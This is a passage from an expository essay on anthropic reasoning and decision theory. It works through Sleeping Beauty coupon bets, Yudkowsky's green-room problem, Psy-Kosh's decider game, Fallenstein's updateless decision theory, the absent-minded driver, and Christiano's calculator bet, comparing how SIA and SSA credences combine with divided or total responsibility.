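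Armstrong accepted that this was essentially how the agreement worked, but he had not invented the idea of a share for the purpose. It is already familiar from cases like the ten voters. That doesn't tell us when to use it, though, and on this point the objection seems right. We could rule out the 50p and 80p prices only because we knew that Beauty wanted the largest total and could work out what each rule would earn her. We found the right price that way, and needed responsibility only to work out how each kind of believer has to count the effect of her choice to reach it.

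Armstrong stresses that nobody can tell the two successful pairings apart by watching what Beauty buys. According to the standard arguments for having consistent probabilities, a person without them will lose money needlessly. Briggs and others have used such arguments to support SIA, but Armstrong thinks they take for granted how much the copies value one another. If a halfer and a thirder make the same bets, neither can lose money that the other keeps.

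A bet on the day doesn't help. A thirder thinks it is Monday with probability 2/3, while a halfer says 3/4. Suppose they can pay x at each waking for a coupon worth £1 on Mondays. On heads a buyer makes 1 − x. On tails she buys two coupons and only one of them pays, so she makes 1 − 2x. The halfer with total responsibility works out:

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (1 − 2x) = 1 − 3x/2

The thirder takes half the credit on tails and works out:

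1/3 × (1 − x) + 2/3 × 1/2 × (1 − 2x) = 2/3 − x

Both stop at 67p, even though the halfer is 75% sure that the coupon will pay.

Armstrong doubts that probabilities of this kind mean much, and if he is right, there may be nothing here to disagree about. He asks whether each of two identical copies who will soon merge into one now has a 50% chance of dying. One of his critics pointed out that a person's choices alone are never enough to separate her beliefs from her wishes, even when there are no copies. Someone who pays a lot for a lottery ticket may think she is likely to win or may just enjoy the draw. The critic held that Beauty's probability for Monday still means something, because it describes what she expects to see if she looks up the date. If so, there could be reasons unrelated to betting to prefer one of the successful pairings.

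### Reasons for belief that don't come from betting

Barlow agrees that bets can't settle the matter, because Beauty first has to decide how to regard the gains and losses of her other copies. He relies instead on cases where two people have the same information, like the telephone call to Room 1. He takes another such case from the philosopher Pittard, in which four people go to sleep and researchers choose one of them at random to be the Waker. Three times that night, the researchers wake the Waker and one of the others, a different one each time. The two talk for a while and then lose their memory of it.

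Suppose Anna wakes and finds Beth beside her. One of them must be the Waker, and they can tell each other everything they know, so it seems obvious that each should give herself a probability of 1/2 of being the Waker. The thirder's rule gives this answer. On the halfer's rule, each gives herself only 1/4 and the other 3/4. Barlow considers this a severe problem for halfers, although Pittard himself accepts the result.

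Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against halfers who follow David Lewis in giving heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes and 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. Ackermans supposes that Beauty has a dream early on both mornings, in which she knows that she is dreaming and can reason normally. She learns nothing about the coin in the dream, so heads still has a probability of 1/2. But part of that 1/2 is the probability that it is Tuesday and the coin fell heads. When the researchers wake her, she can rule this possibility out, so heads must become less likely than tails. If she gave each combination of day and coin 1/4 in the dream, heads drops to 1/3.

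A halfer could answer that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that the dream gives her no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who hasn't dreamed can still work out what she would have believed if she had. To reject this reply, the halfer has to say that two people with the same relevant evidence should believe different things because they got that evidence in different ways.

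Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-Ideal Rationality*, defends Lewis's probabilities with an argument closely related to the dispute about responsibility. On Sunday, Beauty chooses a rule for what to believe when she next wakes, and she wants the resulting beliefs to be as accurate as possible. If the coin lands tails, she will wake twice and apply the rule each time. If she adds up the accuracy of her beliefs at the two wakings, the best rule makes her a thirder. Schwarz has her take the average instead, which makes her a halfer in his version of the experiment. His defense therefore also depends on whether two wakings count for twice as much as one.

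Ackermans objects that the average can include wakings that should be irrelevant. Suppose that on tails Beauty wakes on a million days, and the researchers tell her the date at once on every day except the first two. On Schwarz's rule, when she wakes without knowing the date, she should be 99.9998% sure of heads, because the later wakings take up nearly all of tails' weight in the average, even though she knows she is not in any of them.

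Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. The repaired rule supports halfing again, and he considers this the best defence Lewis's followers have. But he asks why Beauty should care only about her accuracy in the first moments after waking. If she gives equal weight to what she will believe after learning that it is Monday, then on a common measure of accuracy her best initial probability for heads is about 0.42. Someone could still defend halfing by giving a reason to ignore the later beliefs, and Ackermans allows that his argument doesn't apply to other kinds of halfer.

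These arguments favour the thirder's side, but Beauty can't work out what to pay from them unless she also considers how she counts the effect of her purchase. Suppose a halfer has been using total responsibility and paying up to 67p. If Ackermans persuades her to lower her credence in heads to 1/3 and she still counts both coupons, she will pay up to 80p and lose money on average at any price above 67p. To avoid this, she has to switch to divided responsibility at the same time. If she lowers her credence only to 0.42, neither way of counting gives the right limit, because she would pay up to about 73p with total responsibility and only 58p with divided responsibility.

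## Green rooms and nine deciders: whom the credit is divided among

With the coupon, the wakings that shared the credit were the same ones Beauty counted when she worked out how likely tails was, so she never had to ask who should share it. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed a problem in which the two groups are different.

While you sleep, a machine makes 20 copies of you and tosses a coin. On heads it puts 18 of them in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails it reverses the numbers. You wake up in a green room. An experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a bet. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all 20 copies, and you know that the others in green rooms will answer as you do.

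The pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat goes over Yudkowsky's calculation in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023). If the bet goes ahead, the copies gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 between them on heads. On tails they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Before you go to sleep, a plan to accept is therefore worth:

1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52 = −$20

When you wake up and see green walls, you have evidence about the coin. On heads 18 of the 20 copies see green, and on tails only 2 do, so heads now has a probability of 9/10. Accepting is worth:

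9/10 × $12 − 1/10 × $52 = +$5.60

You went to sleep hoping that your copies would refuse, and now you want to accept. You could have predicted this reversal, since you knew that some of your copies would wake up in green rooms and reason this way. Yudkowsky took the reversal as an argument against updating on where you find yourself. An agent who could change how she reasons would stop updating this way before the experiment began.

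Choosing between SIA and SSA doesn't help. The machine makes twenty copies whichever way the coin lands, so both rules give heads a probability of 9/10, as long as SSA counts all twenty as observers of the relevant kind.

Yudkowsky first suspected that he had counted the copies in green rooms twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. So he tried a version in which the copies want only paperclips. If they accept, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The plan to accept is worth −1 paperclip beforehand, but in a green room it seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The conflict remains even though the payoff no longer grows with the number of copies in green rooms.

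### Ten people and a donation

The commenter Psy-Kosh noticed that the problem doesn't need copies. Twenty ordinary people could agree on a plan and then each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 2 green and 18 red. A later restatement uses ten people who want to raise money for a children's charity, and its numbers are easier to follow.

The ten people discuss the game and go to separate rooms, and the organizer tosses a coin. On heads he picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say yea, he donates $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, he donates $700 either way. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

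Beforehand, a plan to say yea is worth 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550, and a plan to say nay is worth $700, so the group should clearly agree on nay.

Suppose you learn that you are a decider. You had a 9/10 chance of being one on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads, so the probability of tails is now 9/10. If the other deciders will answer as you do, yea seems to be worth 9/10 × $1,000 + 1/10 × $100 = $910, and nay is still worth $700. You and every other decider now want to break the agreement.

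Nobody in this game has a copy or loses her memory, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. You know your own name, and learning that you are a decider is ordinary evidence that you had an even chance of receiving. Ape in the coat concludes that if the conflict is a good enough reason not to update on the colour of your room, it is also a good enough reason not to update on ordinary evidence. Few people would accept that. The game still has linked decisions, since the $910 depends on the other eight deciders saying yea if you do.

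The probability of 9/10 isn't the mistake either. In a thousand games, with 500 heads and 500 tails, the organizer tells people they are deciders 5,000 times, and in 4,500 of those cases the coin fell tails. An outsider could use this evidence to raise more money. Suppose he opens one of the ten doors at random and then answers for the whole group. If he finds a decider, he says yea and expects to raise $910. If he doesn't, heads is likely, so he says nay and raises $700. He raises $805 on average, compared with $700 if he always says nay.

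The group can't do this because the organizer doesn't ask everybody. If the coin lands heads, nine people learn they are not deciders and correctly think heads is likely. But only the tenth person gets to answer, and she is the only one misled by her evidence.

### Dividing the donation by nine

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that dividing the responsibility might cancel the effect of the update. In the paperclip version, each copy in a green room would take 1/18 of the credit for the paperclip created on heads and 1/2 of the blame for the three destroyed on tails. Accepting is then worth 9/10 × 1/18 − 1/10 × 3/2 = −0.1, so each copy refuses. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", although he wasn't comfortable with the alternatives either.

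In the donation game, a decider would take a ninth of the credit on tails and all of it on heads. She has to divide the credit this way whether she answers yea or nay, because the nine deciders on tails share the credit for either answer.

yea: 9/10 × $1,000/9 + 1/10 × $100 = $110

nay: 9/10 × $700/9 + 1/10 × $700 = $140

| | Plan made beforehand | Decider who takes full credit | Decider who takes a share |
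|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $550 | $910 | $110 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $140 |

Nay is again the better answer. As with the coupon, taking a share of the credit cancels the effect of the update, so each answer's value is its original value divided by five, the average number of deciders.

The same thing happens in the green rooms, where an average of ten people decide. If each decider counts only an equal share of the result, accepting the bet is worth 9/10 × $12/18 − 1/10 × $52/2 = −$2, a tenth of the plan's value of −$20.

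### Who belongs in the divisor

For the coupon, SIA with divided responsibility gave the same price as SSA with total responsibility. The reader of Armstrong's who thought that responsibility had no place in decision theory pointed out that the two combinations give different answers in Psy-Kosh's game. A follower of SSA gives tails a probability of 9/10 by ordinary updating. If she also takes total responsibility, she wrongly says yea. The number of deciders has already raised her probability of tails, so by taking full credit she counts them twice.

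A follower of SIA who takes a share of the credit gets the right answer only if she divides it among the deciders, whose choices are linked and determine the donation. If she shares it only with people who might be her for all she can tell, she divides by one, because all ten people know who they are, and yea is worth $910 again. If she shares it with everybody in the experiment, she divides by ten on both heads and tails. Yea is then worth $91 and nay $70, so she still says yea.

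The same reader gave another example, in which the people are copies with slightly different evidence. A machine tosses two coins. If both land heads, it makes copies in Rooms 1, 2 and 3. For each of the other three results, it makes a single copy in a different one of these rooms. Every room has a true sign that rules out one of the other two rooms, chosen at random, such as "This is not Room 2". Each copy then chooses one of two coupons for a charity. Coupon A pays $12 if both coins landed heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 if both landed heads and $2.40 otherwise. The charity gets the money only if all the copies choose the same coupon.

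As a plan, A is worth 1/4 × $12 = $3 and B is worth 1/4 × $6 + 3/4 × $2.40 = $3.30, so B is better.

Suppose you wake up and read "This is not Room 2". Under SIA, the probability that both coins landed heads is 1/2, and the sign doesn't change it. If both landed heads, the copy in Room 2 has to choose too, and her choice is linked to yours although you know that you aren't her. If you count her, you divide the payoff for two heads by three. A is then worth 1/2 × $12/3 = $2 and B is worth 1/2 × $6/3 + 1/2 × $2.40 = $2.20, so you choose B, as you would have planned. If you count only the rooms you could be in, Room 1 and Room 3, you divide by two instead. A is then worth $3 and B is worth $2.70, so you choose A.

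Armstrong agreed that people who are identical and people who make the same decision can be different groups, and gave this as a reason for using his anthropic decision theory. He returned to the point in *Anthropic probabilities answering different questions*, writing that his theory and updateless decision theory both group you with all the decisions correlated with your own. The group of "exact copies of me" keeps changing as the copies learn different things, but the group of correlated decisions doesn't, because the theory already takes into account the commitments you would have made beforehand.

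This identifies whom to divide the credit among, but it also makes the division look unnecessary. To find the right divisor, you need to know which choices are linked in each world and what they lead to together. Once you know that, you can work out which plan is best without assigning anyone a share of the credit.

### Choosing a policy for every situation

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* shows how to do this. SUDT stands for simple updateless decision theory, Fallenstein's toy version of updateless decision theory, which is meant to be easy for people to apply to problems like these.

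You begin by listing the possible worlds and giving each world *w* a probability P(*w*). Then you list the situations in which you might have to choose, each defined by what you would know and remember in it, and the actions open to you in each one. A policy *π* assigns an action to every situation. The outcome function *o*(*w*, *π*) gives what happens in world *w* under that policy, and *u* measures how good the outcome is. The theory recommends the policy with the highest expected utility:

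Σ P(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, *π*)), added up over all the worlds

The formula uses your original probabilities and doesn't depend on which situation you are in, so learning that you are a decider can't change the answer.

Fallenstein applies this to an extreme version of Psy-Kosh's game. A powerful being puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. On heads it asks all of them to choose between H and T. On tails it asks one person, picked at random. The being creates a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin landed heads and everybody says H, or if it landed tails and the one person says T. Otherwise it destroys the world. Everybody wants the same outcome.

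There is one heads world, with a probability of 1/1000, and a million tails worlds, one for each person who might have to answer. There are also a million situations, one for each person who might hear the question. If everybody's policy is H, things go well only on heads, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.001. If *n* people would say T, things go well only if the coin falls tails and the being picks one of them. The chance of that is 0.999 × *n*/1,000,000, which increases with *n*, so the best policy is for everybody to say T, which succeeds 99.9% of the time.

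Now suppose the being asks you. This was certain to happen on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If you think the others will answer as you do, H looks much better. But a million people who reason like this will destroy the world 999 times out of 1,000.

One of Fallenstein's readers objected that somebody who updates needn't say H, because she is responsible for only a small part of the decision. The objection works if she takes the right share of the credit. If the coin lands heads, a million people answer, so she takes a millionth, and T is again favoured by 999 to 1.

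Fallenstein gives a different reason for saying T. When the being asks you, you can rule out the tails worlds in which it asked somebody else. Fallenstein argues that your choice still influences those worlds, even though you don't make any choice there, because whoever has to answer is reasoning exactly as you are now and will reach the same conclusion. If your choice is linked to those of the people in the other rooms, it is also linked to what they would have said if the coin had fallen the other way.

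In the donation game, a general policy of yea raises $910 on average when you are a decider. When you aren't, heads is likely, and the same policy raises an average of only 1/10 × $1,000 + 9/10 × $100 = $190. Beforehand, you are equally likely to be a decider or not, so yea as a plan is worth the average of the two amounts, $550. A decider who updates counts only the $910, although the people who produce the $190 follow the same reasoning as she does.

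### Should a decider update anyway?

An evidential decision theorist can say that the $910 is correct. If you are a decider and say yea, and the others answer as you do, you should expect a donation of $910. You want the charity to get as much as possible in the world you are in, and taking a ninth of the credit won't change how much it gets. With halfer beliefs, she agreed with the ex ante policy about the coupon. But here she says yea, and a group that reasons as she does will raise $550,000 in a thousand games, when it could have raised $700,000 by saying nay.

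In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, the statistician Radford Neal defends updating without accepting this result. He uses a version in which twenty people draw balls from an urn and the group's payoffs are the same as in the green rooms. Neal agrees that somebody who draws a green ball should give the mostly green urn a probability of 9/10. He thinks the mistake is to credit her with the value of everybody accepting, because she can only prevent the bet. If the others are going to refuse, her answer makes no difference, so she has no reason to break an agreement to refuse.

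Suppose she thinks that each of the others with a green ball will accept with probability *p*, independently of one another. There are 17 of them if the urn is mostly green and one if it isn't, so accepting is worth:

9/10 × $12 × *p*<sup>17</sup> − 1/10 × $52 × *p*

This is positive only if *p* is above about 0.955. After agreeing with the others to refuse, she would need a very good reason to be that confident that they will accept.

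If she is certain that the others will accept, however, Neal says she should accept too. The group then loses $20 on average, but it would lose $22.80 on average if she alone refused whenever she drew a green ball. Her refusal only has an effect when she holds a green ball, which is nine times as likely when the bet is good as when it is bad.

A causal decision theorist is in the same position in the donation game. If she expects the other deciders to say nay, then nay is worth $700 to her and yea only $10. If she expects them to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay only $70. She therefore says whatever she expects the others to say, so an agreement to say nay is stable. But if the group has settled on yea, no decider who reasons this way will switch, even though they would all do better if everyone said nay.

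Ape in the coat replied that Neal had solved a different and more convenient problem by letting people act independently, when the question was what they should all do. Neal answered that real people don't always act alike, and that we learn almost nothing about them from a thought experiment about programs running on identical inputs. He also shows that people who can act differently sometimes do better by randomizing. His point is fair for ten strangers, who might well disagree about a puzzle like this, but it doesn't help with exact copies, because the problem assumes that they choose alike.

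Another defence of updating appeals to what the decider cares about. One of Fallenstein's readers proposed valuing outcomes differently depending on whether they happen in your own world. If you don't care at all what happens in worlds you know you aren't in, you can use Fallenstein's formula and still choose as an updater would. In the million-person game, H then counts for 0.001 and T for only 0.999/1,000,000, so you say H.

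Fallenstein accepts that somebody with these values should say H, because the theory takes your values as given, but doubts that our values are really like this, for two reasons. First, if you imagine that you are only an abstract computation whose result affects the real world, and not a conscious person, you probably won't feel that you have stopped caring what happens there. This appeals to what Fallenstein would want, and a reader who wants something else can reject it. Second, and more generally, to imitate updating you have to give the same fixed value to every outcome in which you don't consciously make the decision. The value usually makes no difference. But if your choice determines whether you will be conscious at all, you have to compare your life with the fixed value, and the answer can depend on which number you picked. Updating doesn't involve any such number, so it can't be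 the same thing as having these values.

Another reader still wasn't sure that updateless decision theory handles counterfactual mugging correctly. If you copy an updateless agent, both copies care equally about the first copy, but each copy of an ordinary selfish person would care more about itself. The reader thought this selfishness might explain why people want to update, and that we don't yet know whether it is a mistake. This worry matters less in the donation game, because the deciders keep none of the money and all want it to go to the same charity.

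## The absent-minded driver: one choice made twice

In the cases so far, a coin or an organizer determined how many people would choose, but the absent-minded driver's first choice determines whether he makes a second. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show that the usual economic model of a decision becomes ambiguous when somebody forgets what he once knew.

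A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he takes the first exit off the highway, he ends up in a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this when he makes his plan.

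If he has to do the same thing at every exit, he can't get home. Always leaving gets him 0 and always driving on gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Suppose that at each exit he drives on with probability *p*, using a fresh random draw each time. He then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth:

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

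The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He has to make a separate draw at each exit. If he made one draw in the bar and obeyed it at both exits, he would never get home.

### What to think at an exit

If the driver makes the trip 900 times with *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. So when he finds himself at an exit, he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. This is the SIA way of counting, which weights each exit by how often he is there.

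Now suppose he reconsiders his plan, taking for granted that he will follow it at the other exit. If he drives on at the first exit, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, which makes driving on worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are therefore worth:

leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

drive on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

They are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan and can let the random draw decide.

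Piccione and Rubinstein also do the calculation in another way. The driver keeps the same credences but treats his choice of *p* as setting what he does at both exits:

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. He seems to gain 0.2 by driving on less often, but a driver who uses 1/3 at every exit averages only 1 per trip. His tastes haven't changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, so it is odd that reaching one makes him want a worse plan.

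His plan can also be worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit without contradiction, as Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show in *The Forgetful Passenger*. Their passenger rides in a car that leaves at each of two exits with probability 1/2. At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an exit, she should give this a probability of 1/3, because she reaches two exits on any trip that gets past the first. Suppose she can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. She should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, but buy it at every exit. This earns her $5 per trip on average, because she holds two tickets whenever the car passes both.

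### Counting the second exit twice

The driver's mistake becomes clear if he considers driving on slightly more often. At the first exit, driving on instead of leaving gains him 2. At the second it loses him 3, because he gets the motel instead of his home. He reaches the first exit once per trip and the second 2/3 of the time, so the effects balance:

1 × 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0

In the calculation that leads to 1/3, the driver at the first exit attributes both the gain and the loss from driving on to his own choice. The driver at the second exit then counts the loss again but not the gain, so driving on looks worse than it is. Beauty made the same mistake when she combined SIA with total responsibility and paid up to 80p for the coupon.

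Beauty could correct this by taking half the credit on tails, but the driver can't. If he takes half the credit whenever he passes both exits, every amount in the calculation is halved and 1/3 still looks best. By the time he reaches the second exit, he has already passed the first, so he can't claim any credit there for doing so.

He also has to revise his credences if he changes *p*. At *p* = 1/3 he reaches the second exit less often, so he should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first, and the same calculation then gives *p* = 1/2. If he keeps revising, he settles on *p* = 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19 per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan he would have no reason to revise in this way.

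Wei Dai brought the problem to the forum LessWrong in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), and a commenter there let the credences change with *p* from the beginning. The value at an exit is then 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about 0.53. The commenter blamed double counting, because a trip past both exits involves two decisions but yields only one payoff. Double counting explains the 2, but doubling every value can't change which plan is best. The trouble comes from dividing by 1 + *p*, the average number of exits the driver reaches. With the coupon, dividing by the average number of wakings was harmless because Beauty couldn't affect that number. The driver's plan does affect how many exits he reaches, so the division favours plans that bring him to fewer. Taking an equal share of the credit removes the 2 but leaves the 1 + *p*, so he still chooses about 0.53.

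So neither total nor divided responsibility gives the right answer for a driver with SIA credences. He reaches that answer by crediting each choice with only the difference it makes when the other choice stays as planned.

### What he controls at an exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. In passages quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they say that the driver can determine what he does only at the exit where he is. He knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit, but he can coordinate the two choices only in the bar. On this view, the calculation that leads to 1/3 wrongly assumes that he can determine both choices from one exit.

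Piccione and Rubinstein set out this approach in their first paper, but they don't accept that it is the only correct one. They ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Carlsmith could ask the same about his duplicate. It is a good question, but the argument for 1/3 still fails. If a change of mind at this exit is evidence about the next one, it is also evidence about the previous one, and a driver who has been using 1/3 all along can't keep credences of 3/5 and 2/5.

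Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a version in which the driver's choice does control the later exit. A computer program makes the random draw for him. At each exit he can keep the program or replace it with one that uses a different fixed probability of driving on for the rest of the trip. If the new probability is 1/3, and he assumes that he kept the original program at any earlier exit, replacing it now is worth 1.8 and keeping it is worth 1.6. They think that, intuitively, a rational driver should keep a program that gives the best plan, so they see a conflict.

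But the offer gives him new options. If he never replaces the program, he averages 4/3, and if he always replaces it at the first exit, he averages 1. If he replaces it a quarter of the time, he averages 1.375, because he then drives on slightly more often at the first exit than at the second, which he couldn't do before. So he is right that he shouldn't always keep the program, and the plan he made in the bar is no longer the best one available.

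Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, says that problems like this should be rewritten so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one trip. His version has two agents, either of whom may reach the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they must choose alike, the only stable plan is again to drive on with probability 2/3. But the game also has a stable outcome in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who drives on comes first and they get home. The driver can't achieve this, because he can't act as a different agent at each exit. Gilboa's version therefore needs the extra rule that the agents choose alike.

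### When the causal rule agrees with the best plan

The driver's plan was stable when he held his other choice fixed, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of any plan that is best in advance, in finite problems where the agent can randomize afresh each time. At every point such a plan can lead to, each action it might select is at least as good as any alternative, provided the agent's credences match how often the plan brings him to each place and he holds fixed what he does on every other occasion. A causal decision theorist with SIA-type beliefs can therefore always follow an ex ante optimal policy in these problems without wanting to depart from it.

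Jessica Taylor proves a similar result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). In her setting, the world moves through a series of states, and the agent makes an observation in each one. The agent doesn't remember earlier observations, so it has to choose each action from the current one alone. It knows how the world works, and the average number of steps is finite.

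To see why the result holds, suppose a plan sometimes takes action A after a certain observation, and you make it take B slightly more often instead. In each state where the agent has that observation, this changes the plan's value by a small amount that depends on how much better or worse B is than A there, if she otherwise keeps to the old plan. The effects of making two changes on the same trip are much smaller, so you can ignore them. The total change in value is the sum of the changes in each state, weighted by how often the agent reaches that state. SIA uses the same weights, rescaled to add up to 1. So if a causal decision theorist with SIA beliefs preferred B, moving slightly towards B would improve the plan, which means it wasn't the best one.

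For the driver, this is the sum that came to zero, 1 × 2 − 2/3 × 3. The proof doesn't assume that his choices are independent. Even if they are perfectly linked, holding one fixed while varying the other is still the right way to work out the effect of a small change in both.

The proof requires small changes to be possible, so the agent must be able to randomize. Without random draws, the driver's best plan is always to drive on. But when he reaches an exit under that plan, he gives each location a probability of 1/2, so leaving seems to be worth 2 and driving on only 1. If he instead plans always to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit, where driving on once would get him home and earn him 4. Neither plan is stable, and the theorem does not cover this case. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here.

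The result also assumes that if the driver can't tell the second exit from the first, he can't tell the first from the second either. In *The not-so-absent-minded driver* (2003), Oliver Board relaxes this kind of assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is not stable.

Taylor's setting includes counterfactual mugging if the predictor makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. A causal decision theorist who cares about the real agent's money then has a reason to pay, because she may be the copy, as in Newcomb's problem. Under SIA, her probability of being the copy is 1/2, so paying is worth as much to her after she sees heads as it was before the toss.

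### The evidential halfer's version

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld proves the corresponding result for evidential decision theory with SSA-type beliefs. SSA here divides the probability of each possible history only among the occasions on which the agent has the same observation. The agent takes total responsibility for what she does on all of these occasions, which cancels the division and leaves the plan's original value. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) work in the same setting, where, as Cooper and colleagues describe it, choices are linked only through exact copies.

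With *p* = 2/3, a driver who follows this rule assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit and 1/3 to being at the second, because a third of his trips end at the first exit and he splits the probability of the rest equally between the exits. When he chooses *p*, he adds the two halves back together, so he maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*² and gets *p* = 2/3. He also chooses correctly when he can't randomize, because he then compares 1 for always driving on with 0 for always leaving.

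In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the paradox depends on the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty and disappears for halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein had considered the halfer's credences and thought the paradox remained. Whether it does depends on how the halfer uses those credences. If he holds his choice at the other exit fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, driving on is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and leaving is worth only 4/3, so he abandons the plan. To keep to the plan, he has to count the effect of his choice at both exits, like the halfer who bought the coupon.

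One reader of Oesterheld's proof asked what was gained by splitting up the probabilities and then adding them back together. Oesterheld answered that he considered the step nonsense mathematically, but that it gives the evidential theorist the self-locating beliefs she is usually assumed to have.

### Stable plans that are not the best

A causal decision theorist never has to abandon the best plan, but like the deciders who had settled on yea, she may also have no reason to abandon a worse one. Consider a stag hunt between two copies in identical rooms, with the winnings going to a common fund:

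| | The other copy hunts the stag | The other copy hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt the stag | £10 | £3 |
| You hunt a hare | £3 | £6 |

The copies do best if both hunt the stag. But if each expects the other to hunt a hare, both hunt hares, because switching to the stag would reduce the fund from £6 to £3. Their self-locating beliefs make no difference, because the rooms are the same.

The causal rule even allows the worst plan the copies could share. Suppose each copy hunts the stag with probability 3/10 and otherwise hunts hares. If a copy holds the other's plan fixed, hunting the stag and hunting hares are both worth £5.10, so she has no reason to prefer either. The copies would get £6 by always hunting hares and £10 by always hunting the stag. By the theorem, small changes can't improve the best plan. To first order, they don't improve the worst plan here either, because a smooth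 curve is level at the bottom of a dip as well as at the top of a peak.

The driver can fall into a similar trap. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the computer scientists Grove and Halpern noticed that he would accept 4/3 in the bar as a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse it at an exit, where he values the trip at 1.6. Suppose somebody offers him 1.5 at every exit. If he expects to refuse at the other exit, he refuses here too and averages 4/3, even though always accepting would get him 1.5 at the first exit.

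Taylor describes an updateless agent as one who follows the causal rule with SIA beliefs and also has some way to make sure she ends up with the best plan. Aumann and colleagues leave this to the planning stage, but copies who come into existence in their rooms never had a planning stage. Wei Dai suggests that the driver could work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it. He admits that this is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit.

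A causal decision theorist who tries this in the stag hunt can work out that hunting the stag is best for both copies, but she should hunt it only if she thinks the other copy has at least a 3/10 chance of doing so. If she assumes that the other copy will do whatever she does, she has given up the causal rule.

An evidential halfer makes that assumption from the start and hunts the stag. But her advantage depends on both copies seeing the same thing. If one room is green and the other red, a copy in the green room who follows Oesterheld's rule considers changing only what she does when she sees green. She takes the choice in the red room as given, so if she expects a hare hunter there, she hunts a hare too.

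## A bet on a calculator's answer: copies who see different evidence

Copies who start out alike often end up with different evidence, like the copies in the green and red rooms. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a case where this difference can make a terrible bet look attractive.

You want to know whether some mathematical statement X is true. You can't work it out in your head, so you give it a probability of 1/2 and check it on a calculator that shows the right answer 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true". Somebody then offers you a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs you $1,000 if it is false. You are now 99% sure of X, so to you alone the bet is worth:

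0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01

You should clearly refuse. But suppose the universe is big enough to contain N copies of you, who each check X on a calculator of their own, and that everyone whose calculator shows "true" gets the same offer. You care about what all of you win in total, and you are sure that the others with your reading will choose as you do. If X is true, 0.99N of you read "true". If X is false, 0.01N of you do. An evidential decision theorist who has updated on her reading works out that accepting is worth:

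0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about +$0.88N

Before anyone looks at a calculator, a plan to accept after reading "true" is worth:

1/2 × 0.99N × $1 − 1/2 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about −$4.5N

With a hundred copies, about 99 win $1 each if X is true, and about one loses $1,000 if X is false. The plan loses $450.50 on average, yet every copy who reads "true" thinks it is worth $88.01. Each of them bets as if she were 99.99% sure of X, so she would accept even if the possible loss were $9,800, although the plan stops being profitable once that loss reaches $99.

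### When the problem arises

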